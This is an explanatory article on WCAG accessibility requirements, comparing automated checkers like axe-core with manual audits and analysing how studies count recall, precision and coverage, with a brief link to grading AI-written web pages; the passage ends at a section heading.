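# Automated Checkers, Manual Accessibility Audits and the Grading of AI-Written Code

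## What WCAG requires, and how checkers and auditors test for it

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are an international technical standard for making web pages that people with disabilities can use. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops common standards for the web, publishes them. They cover text alternatives for images, captions for video, contrast between text and background, and operation by keyboard alone, among other things. A page can look finished on a monitor and still be unusable for some people. A blind person may rely on a screen reader, a program that speaks the text and announces the controls, and someone who cannot hold a mouse may use the Tab key to move between links.

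People usually use a checker or a manual audit to find out whether a page meets WCAG. A checker is a program that tests the page against a list of rules and reports failures within seconds. In a manual audit, an expert evaluates the page against each requirement, which takes far longer. Checkers find only part of what auditors find. Accessibility specialists have known this for years, but it now also matters because researchers use checkers to grade the pages that AI models write and, in some cases, to train the models. The value of a clean report depends on what WCAG requires and how much of it a program can test.

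### The standard

W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* describes 13 guidelines grouped under four principles: content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has success criteria, which are the requirements that people test. For instance, criterion 1.1.1 requires a text alternative for images and other non-text content, and 1.4.3 sets a minimum contrast for text. Each criterion has a level: A (the minimum), AA or AAA (the strictest).

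The current version is WCAG 2.2, which W3C published in October 2023 and updated in December 2024. New versions add criteria without changing the old ones, except for 4.1.1 Parsing, which is now obsolete, so a page that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0. A successor, WCAG 3, is still an early draft. *Which axe-core failures are real WCAG failures, and which are not* (LoPresti, 2026) counts 55 criteria in version 2.2 that a page must meet to reach level AA, 31 at level A and 24 at level AA.

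Meeting the standard is called conformance. A page conforms at level AA if it satisfies every A and AA criterion, or if its owner provides an alternate version that does. WCAG has no score or partial credit, so a page that satisfies 54 of the 55 criteria does not conform, however minor the failure. A criterion that doesn't apply to anything on the page counts as satisfied, such as the one on captions when the page has no video.

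WCAG conformance applies to whole pages. The UK Department for Education's *Determine conformance* gives the example of a page with an embedded data report. If the report is inaccessible, nobody can claim that the page conforms, even if the content around the report is accessible. Where several pages make up one process, such as an application form, every page in the series must conform.

### How a checker works

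The best-known checker is axe-core, an open-source program from the accessibility company Deque Systems. Deque says axe-core has been downloaded more than five billion times and is used by over 13 million GitHub projects.

To run a test with Deque's axe-core, a developer or a script opens the page in a browser and loads the checker into it as a JavaScript file. By then the browser has run the page's own scripts, built the document tree (the nested structure of headings, links, images and so on) and worked out the final style of every element. The checker reads that tree and those styles. Some of this requires a real browser. According to axe-core's readme, the contrast rule does not work in JSDOM, a simulated browser that developers often use for quick tests.

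Next, axe-core applies its rules. Version 4.13.0, from August 2026, has 105 rules, 89 of which run by default. Each rule selects the elements it concerns and then tests a condition on each one. W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026), a standard format for such rules, calls these two parts the applicability and the expectation. Axe-core's image rule follows W3C's *Image has non-empty accessible name*. It applies to images that the page does not hide from assistive technology. The expectation is that each image either has an accessible name (the text a browser passes to a screen reader, usually from the image's `alt` attribute) or has been marked as decoration by the author.

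The program sorts its results into four lists. Elements that break a rule are listed as violations, elements that meet it as passes, and rules with nothing to test as inapplicable. The fourth list, "incomplete", holds cases that the program could not settle and a person needs to review. According to *Accessibility Guides for WCAG 2.2 (AA)*, these include text whose colour is identical to its computed background.

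LoPresti examined the shipped code and found that eight of the 89 default rules can only return "needs review". One of them checks for captions on video, and another for a way to skip repeated blocks such as menus; both correspond to level A criteria. The checker can therefore report no violations on a page with an uncaptioned video. The sample code in Deque's readme raises an error only when the list of violations is non-empty, so a team that copies it will miss the uncaptioned video unless someone opens the "needs review" list.

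Twenty-seven of the default rules test "best practices", such as an orderly sequence of heading levels, that no WCAG criterion requires. The checker reports failures of these rules as violations too. A raw count of violations therefore combines failures to meet WCAG with departures from Deque's advice, and the mix changes with the version. Deque retired one best-practice rule between versions 4.11 and 4.12, so unchanged pages that had broken it then had fewer violations.

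Even when read correctly, a pass proves less than a failure. One image without a text alternative shows that a page does not satisfy success criterion 1.1.1, but if every image passes the rule, W3C lists the criterion as "needs further testing".

### False alarms and missed failures

Two quantities describe how well a checker does against the failures that are really on a page. Precision is the share of reported failures that are real. Recall is the share of real failures that the checker reports. If TP is the number of real failures reported, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of real failures missed, then

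precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a page has 20 failures and a checker reports eight, all of them real. Its precision is 100% and its recall 40%. (Writers on accessibility do not always use these words. OpenAccess's *Automated accessibility testing* has "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for what is really precision.)

Deque designed axe-core to avoid false positives. In the readme, the company promises "zero false positives (bugs notwithstanding)", and it treats any false positive as a bug to fix. This is a design aim, not a measured result. LoPresti looked for a published false-positive rate for any axe-core rule and found none. Deque aims for zero because many teams run the checker automatically on every change to their code, and some, including OpenAccess, block pages with violations from going live. A false positive can then stop work, and developers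 who meet enough of them switch the tool off.

The company's policy of no false alarms lowers its checker's recall, as image filenames show. Content management systems often fill in a missing text alternative with the name of the image file, so a screen reader user hears something like "image one two three dot jpg". A rule that failed every such image would catch many bad pages, but it would also fail some acceptable images, because a filename is sometimes a good description. W3C's *Proposed Image filename is accessible name for image* includes a passing example of this. ACT Rules' *DEPRECATED — Image filename is accessible name for image* used the match only to select images for a human tester to review. A checker that allows no false alarms has to leave such images unreported or send them for review.

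So a checker's misses are concentrated in the types of failure where a program cannot tell good code from bad. The checker misses these types, called blind spots, on every page, however often they occur.

A third quantity, criterion coverage, is the share of success criteria for which the checker has at least one rule. People often confuse it with recall. By LoPresti's count, axe-core's default rules address 19 of the 55 A and AA criteria, or about 35%. LoPresti warns against taking this as the share of WCAG that axe-core tests. For example, the only default rule for 1.4.1 Use of Color concerns links inside a block of text, though charts, buttons and form errors can also convey information by colour alone. The only default rule for 3.3.2 Labels or Instructions is one of the eight that cannot report a violation.

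Coverage can also understate the share of issues a checker finds. If most failures on real pages fall under a few well-covered criteria, recall will exceed coverage. Deque's claim that axe-core finds 57% of issues on average is therefore consistent with the 35% coverage figure, which is a share of criteria rather than issues.

### What an auditor does

W3C's procedure for an audit is the *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026). The auditor defines the scope, explores the site or product, selects a representative sample, evaluates the sample and reports the findings. Auditors have to sample a site with thousands of pages, but W3C does not allow a conformance claim for a whole site based on a sample, since the remaining pages may contain undetected errors.

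In *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews* (2023), the accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli audited the home page of a popular website against the A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.1. Roselli tested the page with three pairings of screen reader and browser (JAWS with Chrome, NVDA with Firefox, and VoiceOver with Safari), resized the window, and marked every criterion as pass, fail or not applicable.

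Finding many of the problems required interacting with the page. At 200% zoom, the last item in the navigation menu moved outside the window, and scrolling did not bring it back. With the menu open in a narrow window, keyboard focus (the marker of which control will respond to the next key press) could move behind the menu, where the user could not see it. Pressing Escape in the search box closed the search panel but did not return focus to the button that had opened it.

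Other findings required only a reader who understood the page. The page's title repeated the web address, which fails 2.4.2 Page Titled, but axe-core's rule for that criterion checks only that the title is not empty. A set of filter buttons used only colour to show which one was active. The search box displayed the word "Search" but had the accessible name "All articles", so saying "Search" may do nothing for someone who controls the computer by voice. Axe-core has a rule for this mismatch, but it is experimental and off by default.

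The free checkers that Roselli ran on the same page missed most of this. But an audit relies on judgements about which experts can differ. Roselli concedes that this one, which no colleague reviewed, may have been overzealous in places and missed issues in others.

### Three kinds of requirement

The failures a checker can find depend largely on the evidence each requirement calls for. A program can check some requirements from the page as it stands. Others require a person or program to operate the page, and a third group requires the tester to understand what the content means.

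**Decidable from the page as it stands.** Contrast is the clearest example, because WCAG defines it by a formula. W3C's *Technique G18* sets out the calculation. Take the red, green and blue values of a colour, each from 0 to 255, and divide each by 255 to get a number *c*. If *c* is at most 0.04045, divide it by 12.92; otherwise compute ((*c* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. The results, R, G and B, give the relative luminance of the colour:

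L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

The contrast ratio between text and background is then

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker. Criterion 1.4.3 requires at least 4.5:1 for text of ordinary size and 3:1 for large text.

In one example from Roselli's findings, the hint text in the form fields of the site's dark theme was grey (#757575) on a nearly black background (#202124). The grey has a luminance of 0.1779 and the background 0.0152, so the contrast ratio is 0.2279 / 0.0652, or about 3.5:1, and the text fails. On a white background, whose luminance is 1, the same grey gives 1.05 / 0.2279, or about 4.6:1, and passes.

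Calculating a contrast ratio requires no judgement, and a program does it better than a person. But the program tests the page only in its current state. A checker run only on a light theme can't test the colours of the dark one, and Roselli notes that testers have to rerun these tools for each window size, orientation and state. Text over a photograph is harder to check because it has no single background colour. Three of the four contrast failures in the audit involved text over a video or an image.

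Some WCAG criteria can be tested only by operating the page. Criterion 2.1.2 forbids keyboard traps, so a user who can move focus to a control with the keyboard must also be able to move it away with the keyboard. The fault is usually in the page's behaviour, which a snapshot of the document tree does not show. Criterion 2.4.3, on focus order, likewise concerns what happens as the user presses Tab repeatedly. Deque University's *List of Axe HTML 4.13 rules* contains no rule for either criterion.

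A program that drove the browser and pressed the keys itself could overcome part of this limit of inspecting a still page. Such a program is well suited to detecting keyboard traps, since focus either escapes or it does not. However, W3C's *Proposed Focusable element has no keyboard trap via standard navigation* passes a page if the user can escape in one direction, forward or backward, and according to its background notes, this may not be enough to satisfy the criterion. Focus order is harder to automate, because the tester must also decide whether the order makes sense for the task.

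Some tests depend on meaning. W3C has two test rules for the text alternatives of images. The one that axe-core follows requires the text to exist. The other, *Image accessible name is descriptive*, requires the text to serve the same purpose as the image, so the tester has to look at the image and know why it is on the page. W3C's failing example is its own logo with the text alternative "ERCIM logo", which names a different organisation.

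A semantic fault occurs when a required attribute is present but conveys nothing useful. It can be subtler than a missing attribute and just as harmful. *What Automated Testing Misses*, by mgifford, lists examples such as `alt="Image"` and `alt="Picture"`, which satisfy the rule but don't describe the image to a blind reader.

A single success criterion can involve more than one of the three kinds. Under criterion 1.1.1, a program can decide whether a text alternative exists, but whether it is the right text depends on meaning. Axe-core has several rules for this criterion, so 1.1.1 counts as covered even though the rules don't settle whether the text is right.

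### A page that passes and fails

The following fragment combines two of W3C's failing examples. It sits in a page that has a title, a declared language and the browser's default colours.

```html
<main>
  <h1>Membership</h1>
  <img src="w3c-logo.png" alt="ERCIM logo">
  <a href="/terms">Terms</a>
  <button onblur="setTimeout(() => this.focus(), 10)">Join</button>
  <a href="/help">Help</a>
</main>
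```

None of axe-core's default rules should fail the page. The image has a text alternative, and the contrast is high enough. Both links and the button contain text, so each has a name. The page also has a main heading and all its content is inside a `main` element, as the best-practice rules require.

An auditor would fail it on two criteria. A screen reader announces the wrong organisation for the logo, which breaks 1.1.1. It also breaks 2.1.2, because a person who relies on the keyboard can reach the "Join" button but cannot leave it. Pressing Tab moves focus from "Terms" to "Join" and then to "Help", but focus jumps back to the button ten milliseconds after leaving it. The same happens in the other direction with Shift+Tab.

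Both criteria are at level A, so the page doesn't conform at any level. Changing the text alternative to "W3C logo" and deleting the `onblur` attribute would repair it. Axe-core would report the same result for the repaired page as for the broken one.

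## Tests of checkers against planted faults and expert findings

To measure a checker's recall, testers need a list of a page's failures compiled without using that checker. Some testers plant the failures themselves. Others have experts audit an existing page, then compare the checker's results with the experts' findings. Testers have used both methods for more than a decade, and a single checker usually finds well under half of the failures. Results range from 0% to about 40%, and much of that variation comes from which failures the testers included and how they counted them.

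### Pages with planted barriers

In 2017 the accessibility team of the UK Government Digital Service (GDS) built a page that broke as many accessibility rules as it could. The page had 143 barriers in 19 categories, according to *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017). Some were simple, such as images without an `alt` attribute. The team expected checkers to miss others, such as flashing content without a warning. The team then ran ten checkers on the page, all free or free to try.

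Tenon found the most barriers of any single tool, 37%, when errors and warnings are counted. Asqatasun found the most, 41%, when prompts for a manual check are counted too. Google Developer Tools found the fewest, 17%. The ten tools together found 71%. The 42 barriers that every tool missed included links identified by colour alone, tables with empty cells and long passages in italics. No A or AA criterion forbids italics, so these percentages are not strictly recall for WCAG failures.

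GDS kept the test going for another year. By April 2018, its results page, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, covered 13 tools and 142 barriers and gave each tool two scores. The first score counted only the barriers that a tool reported outright. SortSite led with 40%, while axe found 29% and the Nu Html Checker 13%. The second score also counted potential barriers that the tool left for a person to check. This raised FAE from 28% to 50% and Asqatasun from 25% to 47%, but axe only from 29% to 30%, so the ranking depends on whether someone checks the potential barriers.

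All of these figures are now out of date. GDS tested a version of axe earlier than 3.0, and the current release is 4.13. Mehmet (2017), one of the page's builders, told a mailing list that the team had already updated the results for WAVE because the tool had improved, and that Asqatasun's makers had reported discrepancies in the results for their tool.

In the comments under the GDS post, specialists argued about whether such a page is a fair test. Wilco Fiers, who co-led the W3C group on accessibility test rules, objected that nobody designs checkers for such an unrealistic page, which skews the results. Anika Henke, replying for the project, said that isolated faults are easier to score reliably, but conceded that the test pages lacked context and wondered whether a fully accessible page with one faulty snippet would be ideal. Steve Green thought the page was too easy because it had no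 custom form controls, date pickers, carousels or other scripted components. In Green's experience, these components cause most serious failures, and tools handle them poorly.

A test in autumn 2023 came closer to what Henke and Green wanted. Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* describes a working online shop where a visitor could search for a product, register and pay. Equal Entry, a manual accessibility testing company, started from a standard shop template and removed the template's existing defects. It then planted 104 new defects across 31 pages, each in only one place, with at least one for 47 of the 50 A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.1. (The other three, such as live captions, didn't apply to a shop.) Six well-known scanners each found between 4 and 11 of the defects. The precision figures below are calculated from Equal Entry's counts.

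| Scanner | Planted defects found (of 104) | Recall | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.8% | 63 | 7% |
| B | 9 | 8.7% | 12 | 43% |
| C | 7 | 6.7% | 46 | 13% |
| D | 11 | 10.6% | 2 | 85% |
| E | 9 | 8.7% | 3 | 75% |
| F | 4 | 3.8% | 474 | 1% |

Scanner F reported 478 problems and scanner D reported only 13, but D found almost three times as many real problems. A long list of violations is therefore poor evidence that a checker is thorough.

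The letters stand for commercial products. Many of their licences forbid customers to publish benchmarks, so Equal Entry did not name the scanners, and outsiders can't check the result for any particular tool. Evinced, which sells accessibility testing tools, paid for the study, but by agreement its own products were not tested. Equal Entry also ignored anything a scanner labelled an alert rather than a violation, which lowers the scores of tools that report more problems as alerts.

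### How the mix of faults sets the score

GDS's best tool found 37% of the barriers and Equal Entry's best found 10.6%. Checkers did not get worse between 2017 and 2023. The two pages contained different faults, and a checker's recall on any page is an average weighted by the faults on it:

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the share of faults of type *i* that the checker finds, and wᵢ is the share of the page's faults that belong to that type. Suppose a checker finds every missing text alternative but none of the wrong ones. Its recall is 50% on a page with ten of each, and 90% on a page with 18 missing and two wrong.

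A tester who plants faults can measure the r's but has to choose the w's. Roselli made this point about Equal Entry's test, noting that a failure of criterion 1.1.1 can be written so that every tool catches it or so that every tool misses it. Equal Entry's design gave rare criteria about as much weight as common ones. It also planted each defect once, whereas on a real shop's site a fault in the template would appear on every page built from it. Equal Entry warns that results are highly sensitive to the mix of defects on a site.

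A checker can be guaranteed a perfect score if it is tested only on the types of fault it was built to detect. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) describes a program that found all 57 faults planted in a set of 42 pages and raised no false alarms on the 12 clean pages in the set. Its developers had planted eight types of fault and built the program to detect those eight, using two axe-core rules and five tests of their own, one of which narrows the window to 320 pixels to check whether the content still fits. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but it could still miss every fault of any other type.

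Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026), in *InterA11y*, assembled 682 small test cases for ten criteria that often need manual or interactive testing, such as focus order, keyboard traps and error messages. W3C's test rules supplied 223 of the cases. An AI coding agent wrote the other 459 from rules the researchers had drawn up, and two of the researchers checked each one. In all, 316 cases contained a failure and 366 did not.

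Zhong and colleagues ran 11 rule-based checkers on this set. They also searched the rules of all 11 for the best combination and settled on 65 rules. This combination had a recall of 33.5%, higher than that of any single rule-based checker, but 30.3% of its reports were false. Even that recall is an overestimate, because the researchers picked the rules using the same cases they scored them on. On average, 36.4% of a checker's reports were false. Only axe-core raised no false alarms, which is some evidence that Deque comes close to its aim of zero false positives. The researchers call the set a stress test that oversamples edge cases.

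Testers who plant faults know exactly how many failures there are, can include clean pages to count false alarms, and can rerun the test whenever a tool changes. The main advantage of the method is that it can expose blind spots. If a checker misses thirty keyboard traps written in thirty different ways, it almost certainly can't detect keyboard traps. This requires many examples of each type, because with only one, the score for that type can only be 0% or 100%. Planted pages can't be used to measure a checker's recall on ordinary websites, because the faults aren't planted at the rates at which developers make them. Researchers now also plant faults to test language models that act as judges.

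### Scoring checkers against experts

Auditing real pages avoids having to choose the mix of faults, since the site's developers have already made the mistakes. Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013), in *Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools*, compared six tools with expert evaluations of Australian websites under WCAG 2.0. The tools covered 23% to 50% of the success criteria, and their recall ("completeness" in the study) ranged from 14% to 38%. Some of the tools with higher recall had lower precision, at 66% to 71%, which Vigo and colleagues attributed to the trade-off between recall and false alarms.

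Karl Groves, an accessibility consultant who has built testing tools, published a long critique of the study. Part of it objects to the subtitle, *Measuring the Harm of Sole Reliance on Automated Tests*, because the study doesn't show that anyone relies solely on tools or that anyone was harmed. This objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the recall figures.

Other objections concern the study's method. By Groves's account, three of the six tools (TAW, Total Validator and AChecker) did not test the browser's document tree, so they could not detect content added by the page's scripts. The study gave no version numbers or settings for the tools. The three experts each chose their own screen readers, browser extensions and even other checkers, with no common procedure that a reader could follow. They discussed their differences and consulted a blind accessibility expert when they couldn't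 agree. Groves also considered the study unfit as a benchmark because it acknowledges that experts make mistakes and calls its count of violations an estimate. Vigo replied that the team had shared its data so that others could replicate the work. Groves answered that raw counts of issues weren't enough for that.

The objection about the document tree is serious, and the low end of the range may reflect tools that were already out of date in 2013. But outdated tools can't account for the whole gap, because axe-core reads the document tree and had a recall of 36% in a similar test in 2026. Groves overstates the problem with the experts. Experts do disagree, and an imperfect list of failures makes the recall figure imprecise, but not worthless. For the best tool's recall to be 76% instead of 38%, half of the failures the experts listed would have to be wrong, and the tool would have to have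 repeated none of those mistakes. The true figure could also be lower, if the experts and the tools overlooked some of the same failures.

Roselli's 2023 audit of one home page showed a much wider gap. He found 37 distinct failures under 18 criteria. On the same page, WAVE found none, Deque's axe browser extension two, ARC Toolkit three and IBM's Equal Access checker five. The audit therefore found 7.4 times as many failures as the best tool. None of the four tools reported any failure at level AA, and all of them missed the two failures that Roselli rated critical, the unreachable menu item and the focus behind the open menu. Roselli repeated the result in *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat!* (2025) as a warning about vendors' marketing, but did not run a new test.

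The gap shrinks if one counts every instance of a failure. Roselli counted each distinct failure once, however many elements shared it. By that count, IBM's checker matched four of the 37 failures, or 11%; its fifth report came under a criterion that Roselli had passed. But two of those four failures affected 28 links each. The instances in Roselli's tables add up to 185, and IBM's checker found 59 of them, or 32%, which is about three times the recall for the same tool on the same page. This is why Roselli, in a 2025 post, urges buyers to ask what a vendor advertising 57% coverage of issues means by an "issue".

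One home page is also a very small sample, and this one was unusual because it belonged to a site for web developers. If the people who ran the site had already used a checker and fixed what it reported, most of the failures left for Roselli to find would have been ones that checkers can't detect.

### Recent tests on real pages

Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, used audit reports that the Library Accessibility Alliance had commissioned on scholarly websites. From these they built 250 records covering 24 pages of 11 sites. Each record asks whether a certain page fails a certain criterion. The auditors had reported a failure in 78 of them. Axe-core found 28 of the 78, a recall of 36%, and three of its 31 reports had no match in the audits, so its precision was 90%. The results by criterion are more informative than the average:

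| Criterion | Records with a failure | Found by axe-core |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | 17 | 16 |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | 17 | 8 |
| 2.4.4 Link Purpose | 4 | 2 |
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | 5 | 1 |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | 8 | 1 |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | 8 | 0 |
| 2.4.3 Focus Order | 7 | 0 |
| Eight other criteria | 12 | 0 |

Axe-core caught nearly every failure of 4.1.2, which requires that assistive technology be able to determine what each control is and what state it is in. It caught none of the failures of keyboard access or focus order, as expected, because it doesn't press any keys. The contrast result is surprising because a formula determines whether contrast passes, but the result is based on only five records and could easily have been different.

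Based on the table, axe-core's recall would fall from 36% to about 15% if each of the 15 criteria had equal weight, as in a test that plants one fault per criterion. The weighting alone would account for much of the gap in recall between this study and Equal Entry's, even if the checker could detect the same faults in both.

Two features of the design inflate axe-core's 36% recall. Some of the auditors had used axe themselves, and without the findings that came from it, recall drops to 28%. Mishra and colleagues also gave credit whenever axe-core reported any failure of the right criterion on the right page, even if the auditor had a different element in mind. The precision figure, on the other hand, may be too low. The researchers assumed that a page met a criterion if the audit report listed no failure of it, but auditors don't write down everything, so some of the three "false" reports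 could be real failures. The pages were also saved copies, which don't always behave like the live site, but leaving out the ten records that depended on missing behaviour lowers recall only to 35%.

Zhong and colleagues followed their stress test with a test on real pages. They drew elements at random from 54 saved pages of sites such as Amazon, the BBC and Reddit. An accessibility expert and one of the researchers judged each element against one criterion. The final set had 197 elements, 107 of them with a failure. Axe-core scored highest among individual rule-based checkers on a combined measure of precision and recall. Only 2.4% of its reports were false. Its recall was similar to that of existing checkers that use language models, the best of which found 44.4% of the failures.

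False reports from the combination of 65 rules fell from 30.3% on the test cases to 9.7% on real pages. Precision, like recall, depends on the cases used, because a set with many cases designed to trigger false reports makes them look more common than they are in ordinary use.

Results are similar for mobile apps. *ScreenAudit* (2025) scored tools on apps whose errors experts had labelled, and Google's Accessibility Scanner had a recall of 31% and a precision of 73%.

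### Running several checkers at once

If one checker finds a third of the failures, several together might find most of them. In the GDS test, ten tools found almost twice as many barriers as the best one alone. In *Accessibility Metatesting*, Pool (2023) ran nine tools on 121 ordinary pages of interest to CVS Health, an American healthcare company, and sorted the tools' 1,327 tests into 245 types of issue. For each of 112 types, only one tool reported any instances.

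The tools often disagreed even when they tested for the same thing. Eight of them reported links without an accessible name, but WAVE found 240 such links and the Nu Html Checker found two. Adding WAVE to axe-core raised the number of reported instances by 39%, and adding QualWeb raised it by 188%. In all 72 pairings that Pool compared, the second tool reported something the first had missed. In 4% of the runs, the tool failed and reported nothing about the page.

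However, Pool treated every report as correct and had no expert list to check them against. The study therefore can't distinguish a false alarm raised by only one tool from a real failure detected by only one tool. Given the error rates in Equal Entry's and Zhong and colleagues' tests, much of the disagreement is probably noise. Pool also assumed that when two tools reported the same type of issue on a page, the longer list included everything in the shorter one, which hides some real differences. The study shows convincingly that the tools are not interchangeable, but it can't show how many more real failures a team would find by running all nine. The GDS figure of 71% doesn't show how many false alarms the extra tools would add, because GDS didn't publish a count.

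Automated checkers still differ widely in how many problems they find. Adience's *Comparing automated accessibility tools* (2026) ran five tools on six well-known websites and counted only the reports that its team confirmed. The totals ranged from 11 to 67 at level A, and one tool had no valid findings at level AA on any site. AudioEye commissioned the study and its tool came first, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. Adience left false positives out of the comparison, and the study gives no recall for any tool because nobody audited the sites in full.

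Adding more checkers of the same kind does little to find failures that appear only when someone uses the page. A program that operates the page can find some of these without a language model. Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A11yLTLNav*, wrote rules about sequences of events, such as that keyboard focus must move into a dialog once it opens. Their program presses keys at random and checks whether the page obeys the rules. On 31 websites generated to resemble real ones, it reported 309 navigation failures, of which 274 proved correct, more than any of the checkers they compared it with. Some of these were usability problems and not WCAG failures, and the count doesn't show what share of all the failures the program found. But Zhong and colleagues found something similar on their real pages, where rules from two checkers built to test keyboard navigation helped the combination find 42.9%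 of the keyboard and focus failures, with one false report in four.

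## What audit records show, and why published figures differ

The best-known figure for the share of accessibility issues a checker finds is also one of the highest. In March 2021, Deque announced that axe-core had found 57% of the issues in the company's audit records, while in tests with planted faults and expert findings, a single checker usually finds well under half. Deque published its totals for every criterion, and they show that much of the 57% comes from the way the company counted.

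### Deque's audit records

Deque's *Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* covers more than 13,000 pages or page states from over 2,000 audits for companies in many industries. A page with a dialog open is a different state from the same page with it closed. Deque's staff tested each page by hand and with the company's automated tools, which run the axe-core rules. If they audited a page more than once, the study used only the first audit. The audits recorded 294,958 issues at levels A and AA, of which axe-core found 169,242, or 57.38%.

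Deque wanted to refute the common belief that checkers cover only 20% to 30% of accessibility testing. It argued that this figure comes from counting success criteria. Deque's own records give a similar result when counted that way, with axe-core finding issues under 16 of 50 criteria, or 32%. But a few criteria account for most of the failures on real pages, and axe-core has rules for the most common ones. Deque also considers the number of issues a better guide to how much work is needed. A page with ten unlabelled form fields usually needs ten repairs, even though all ten come under one criterion.

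This argument is sound for a manager planning repairs, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a page conforms, because a single failure of any criterion means that it does not.

The records show how uneven the detection is:

| Criterion | Share of all issues | Found by axe-core |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | 30.1% | 83% |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | 16.4% | 54% |
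| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | 12.3% | 45% |
| 4.1.1 Parsing | 11.7% | 90% |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | 8.0% | 68% |
| 2.4.3 Focus Order | 3.2% | 0% |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | 3.2% | 2% |
| 2.4.7 Focus Visible | 2.5% | 0% |
| All others | 12.6% | 15% |

Axe-core's share of the issues falls from 57% to 46% if contrast is excluded, to 53% if Parsing (the obsolete criterion on errors in the HTML code) is excluded, and to 37% if both are. Giving every criterion equal weight would lower it to about 12%.

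Deque is only partly right about where the low figures come from, because one of the three sources it cites for them, the GDS test, counted barriers rather than criteria.

Deque makes axe-core and used its press release about the study (Deque, 2021) to promote a new product, axe DevTools Pro. This commercial interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but several features of the method favour the tool. The study counts everything axe-core reported as an issue, which in effect assumes that the checker's precision is 100%. It leaves out failures that both the checker and the auditors missed. A checker also records every faulty element, whereas an auditor may write one entry for a problem repeated on a page, and Deque does not explain how its auditors handled repeats.

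Using first audits also affects the result, because a company that has never had an audit is less likely to have already fixed the failures that checkers find. The result therefore applies best to sites that nobody has cleaned up. A team that runs axe-core on every change can expect it to find a much smaller share of the remaining failures.

Other choices lowered the figure. Deque left out results that needed a person's review, and it counted a fault in a shared header or footer only once, however many pages included it. Deque says counting every repeat would have raised the percentage.

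The study is also more than five years old, and axe-core has gained rules since. Version 4.14, which Deque released in October 2026, returns a result for any control whose accessible name doesn't contain its visible label. In the 2021 records, axe-core found only 32 of 527 such failures. Yet finding all 527 would have raised the overall figure by less than 0.2 percentage points, because that figure counts issues by volume and these failures are rare.

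### Adding a person's answers

A later study, Deque's *Semi-Automated Accessibility Testing Coverage Report*, raises the figure to 80.39%. The additional 23.01 points come from the company's Intelligent Guided Tests, in which a developer answers questions about the page and carries out short exercises. The seven tests cover keyboard use, dialogs, interactive elements, page structure, lists, images and forms.

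The developer has to use judgement to answer the questions the software presents. For an image, the developer decides whether the text alternative serves the same purpose as the picture. For the keyboard, the developer checks whether a visible marker shows where the focus is. The increase from 57% to 80% therefore comes from manual testing by people who aren't accessibility experts.

Deque's researchers went through the standard descriptions that its auditors use for manual findings and worked out which of those issues a guided test could have uncovered. On this basis the report credits the combined method with every failure of 1.1.1 and 2.4.7. This assumes that developers never give a wrong answer, but Deque did not measure how well they perform such tests. A trial with real developers would almost certainly produce a lower figure. The remaining 19.61% needs an expert and includes status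 messages that a screen reader doesn't announce and content that disappears when the user zooms to 200%.

### One page, four scores

An invented page can illustrate the effect of the counting method. Suppose an auditor finds ten types of failure on the page, with 100 instances in all, and a checker detects every instance of three types and none of the other seven.

| Failure | Criterion | Instances | Reported by the checker |
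|---|---|---|---|
| Text with too little contrast | 1.4.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Icon buttons without a name | 4.1.2 | 15 | 15 |
| Images without a text alternative | 1.1.1 | 12 | 12 |
| Images with the wrong text alternative | 1.1.1 | 8 | 0 |
| Links with no visible focus marker | 2.4.7 | 20 | 0 |
| Menu items the keyboard can't reach | 2.1.1 | 6 | 0 |
| Form fields with borders too faint to see | 1.4.11 | 4 | 0 |
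| Required fields marked only by colour | 1.4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Illogical focus order | 2.4.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Page title that doesn't describe the page | 2.4.2 | 1 | 0 |

The checker reports 57 of the 100 instances, so it scores 57%. It reports three of the ten types of failure, which is 30%. The page fails nine criteria, and the checker reports at least one failure under three of them, which is 33%. If the unit is the page, the checker scores 100%, because it correctly reports that this page fails.

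These scores measure different things. Counting instances comes closest to measuring what users encounter, because someone with low vision has to struggle with each of the 30 passages of faint text. Counting types shows the range of problems that a checker can recognise. Counting criteria gives a similar picture but can overstate how much the checker detects. Here the checker receives credit for 1.1.1 despite missing all eight wrong text alternatives. Counting pages shows that a site has problems, but not how many of them the checker missed.

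Instances are also the easiest count to inflate. Suppose the 30 faint passages all take their grey from one line in the stylesheet, the file that sets a page's colours and layout. If the site's owner then adds 70 more passages in the same style, the checker will report 127 of 170 instances, or 75%, although the checker is no better and the page still has the same ten types of failure.

Counting the faulty line as one error would lower the score to 28 of 71, or 39%. Correcting the colour removes a hundred failures with one edit, and the checker's recall on the repaired page is 27 of 70, also 39%.

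The argument from effort is weaker because one repair may fix a hundred contrast errors, while ten missing labels may need ten repairs. Contrast is also the largest category in Deque's records. Deque merged repeated issues only where pages shared a template, and it did not report how many of its 88,714 contrast issues had a common cause. Scores for AI-written pages have the same weakness when they count instances, because contrast errors make up so much of the total.

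### What a scan of a million home pages can show

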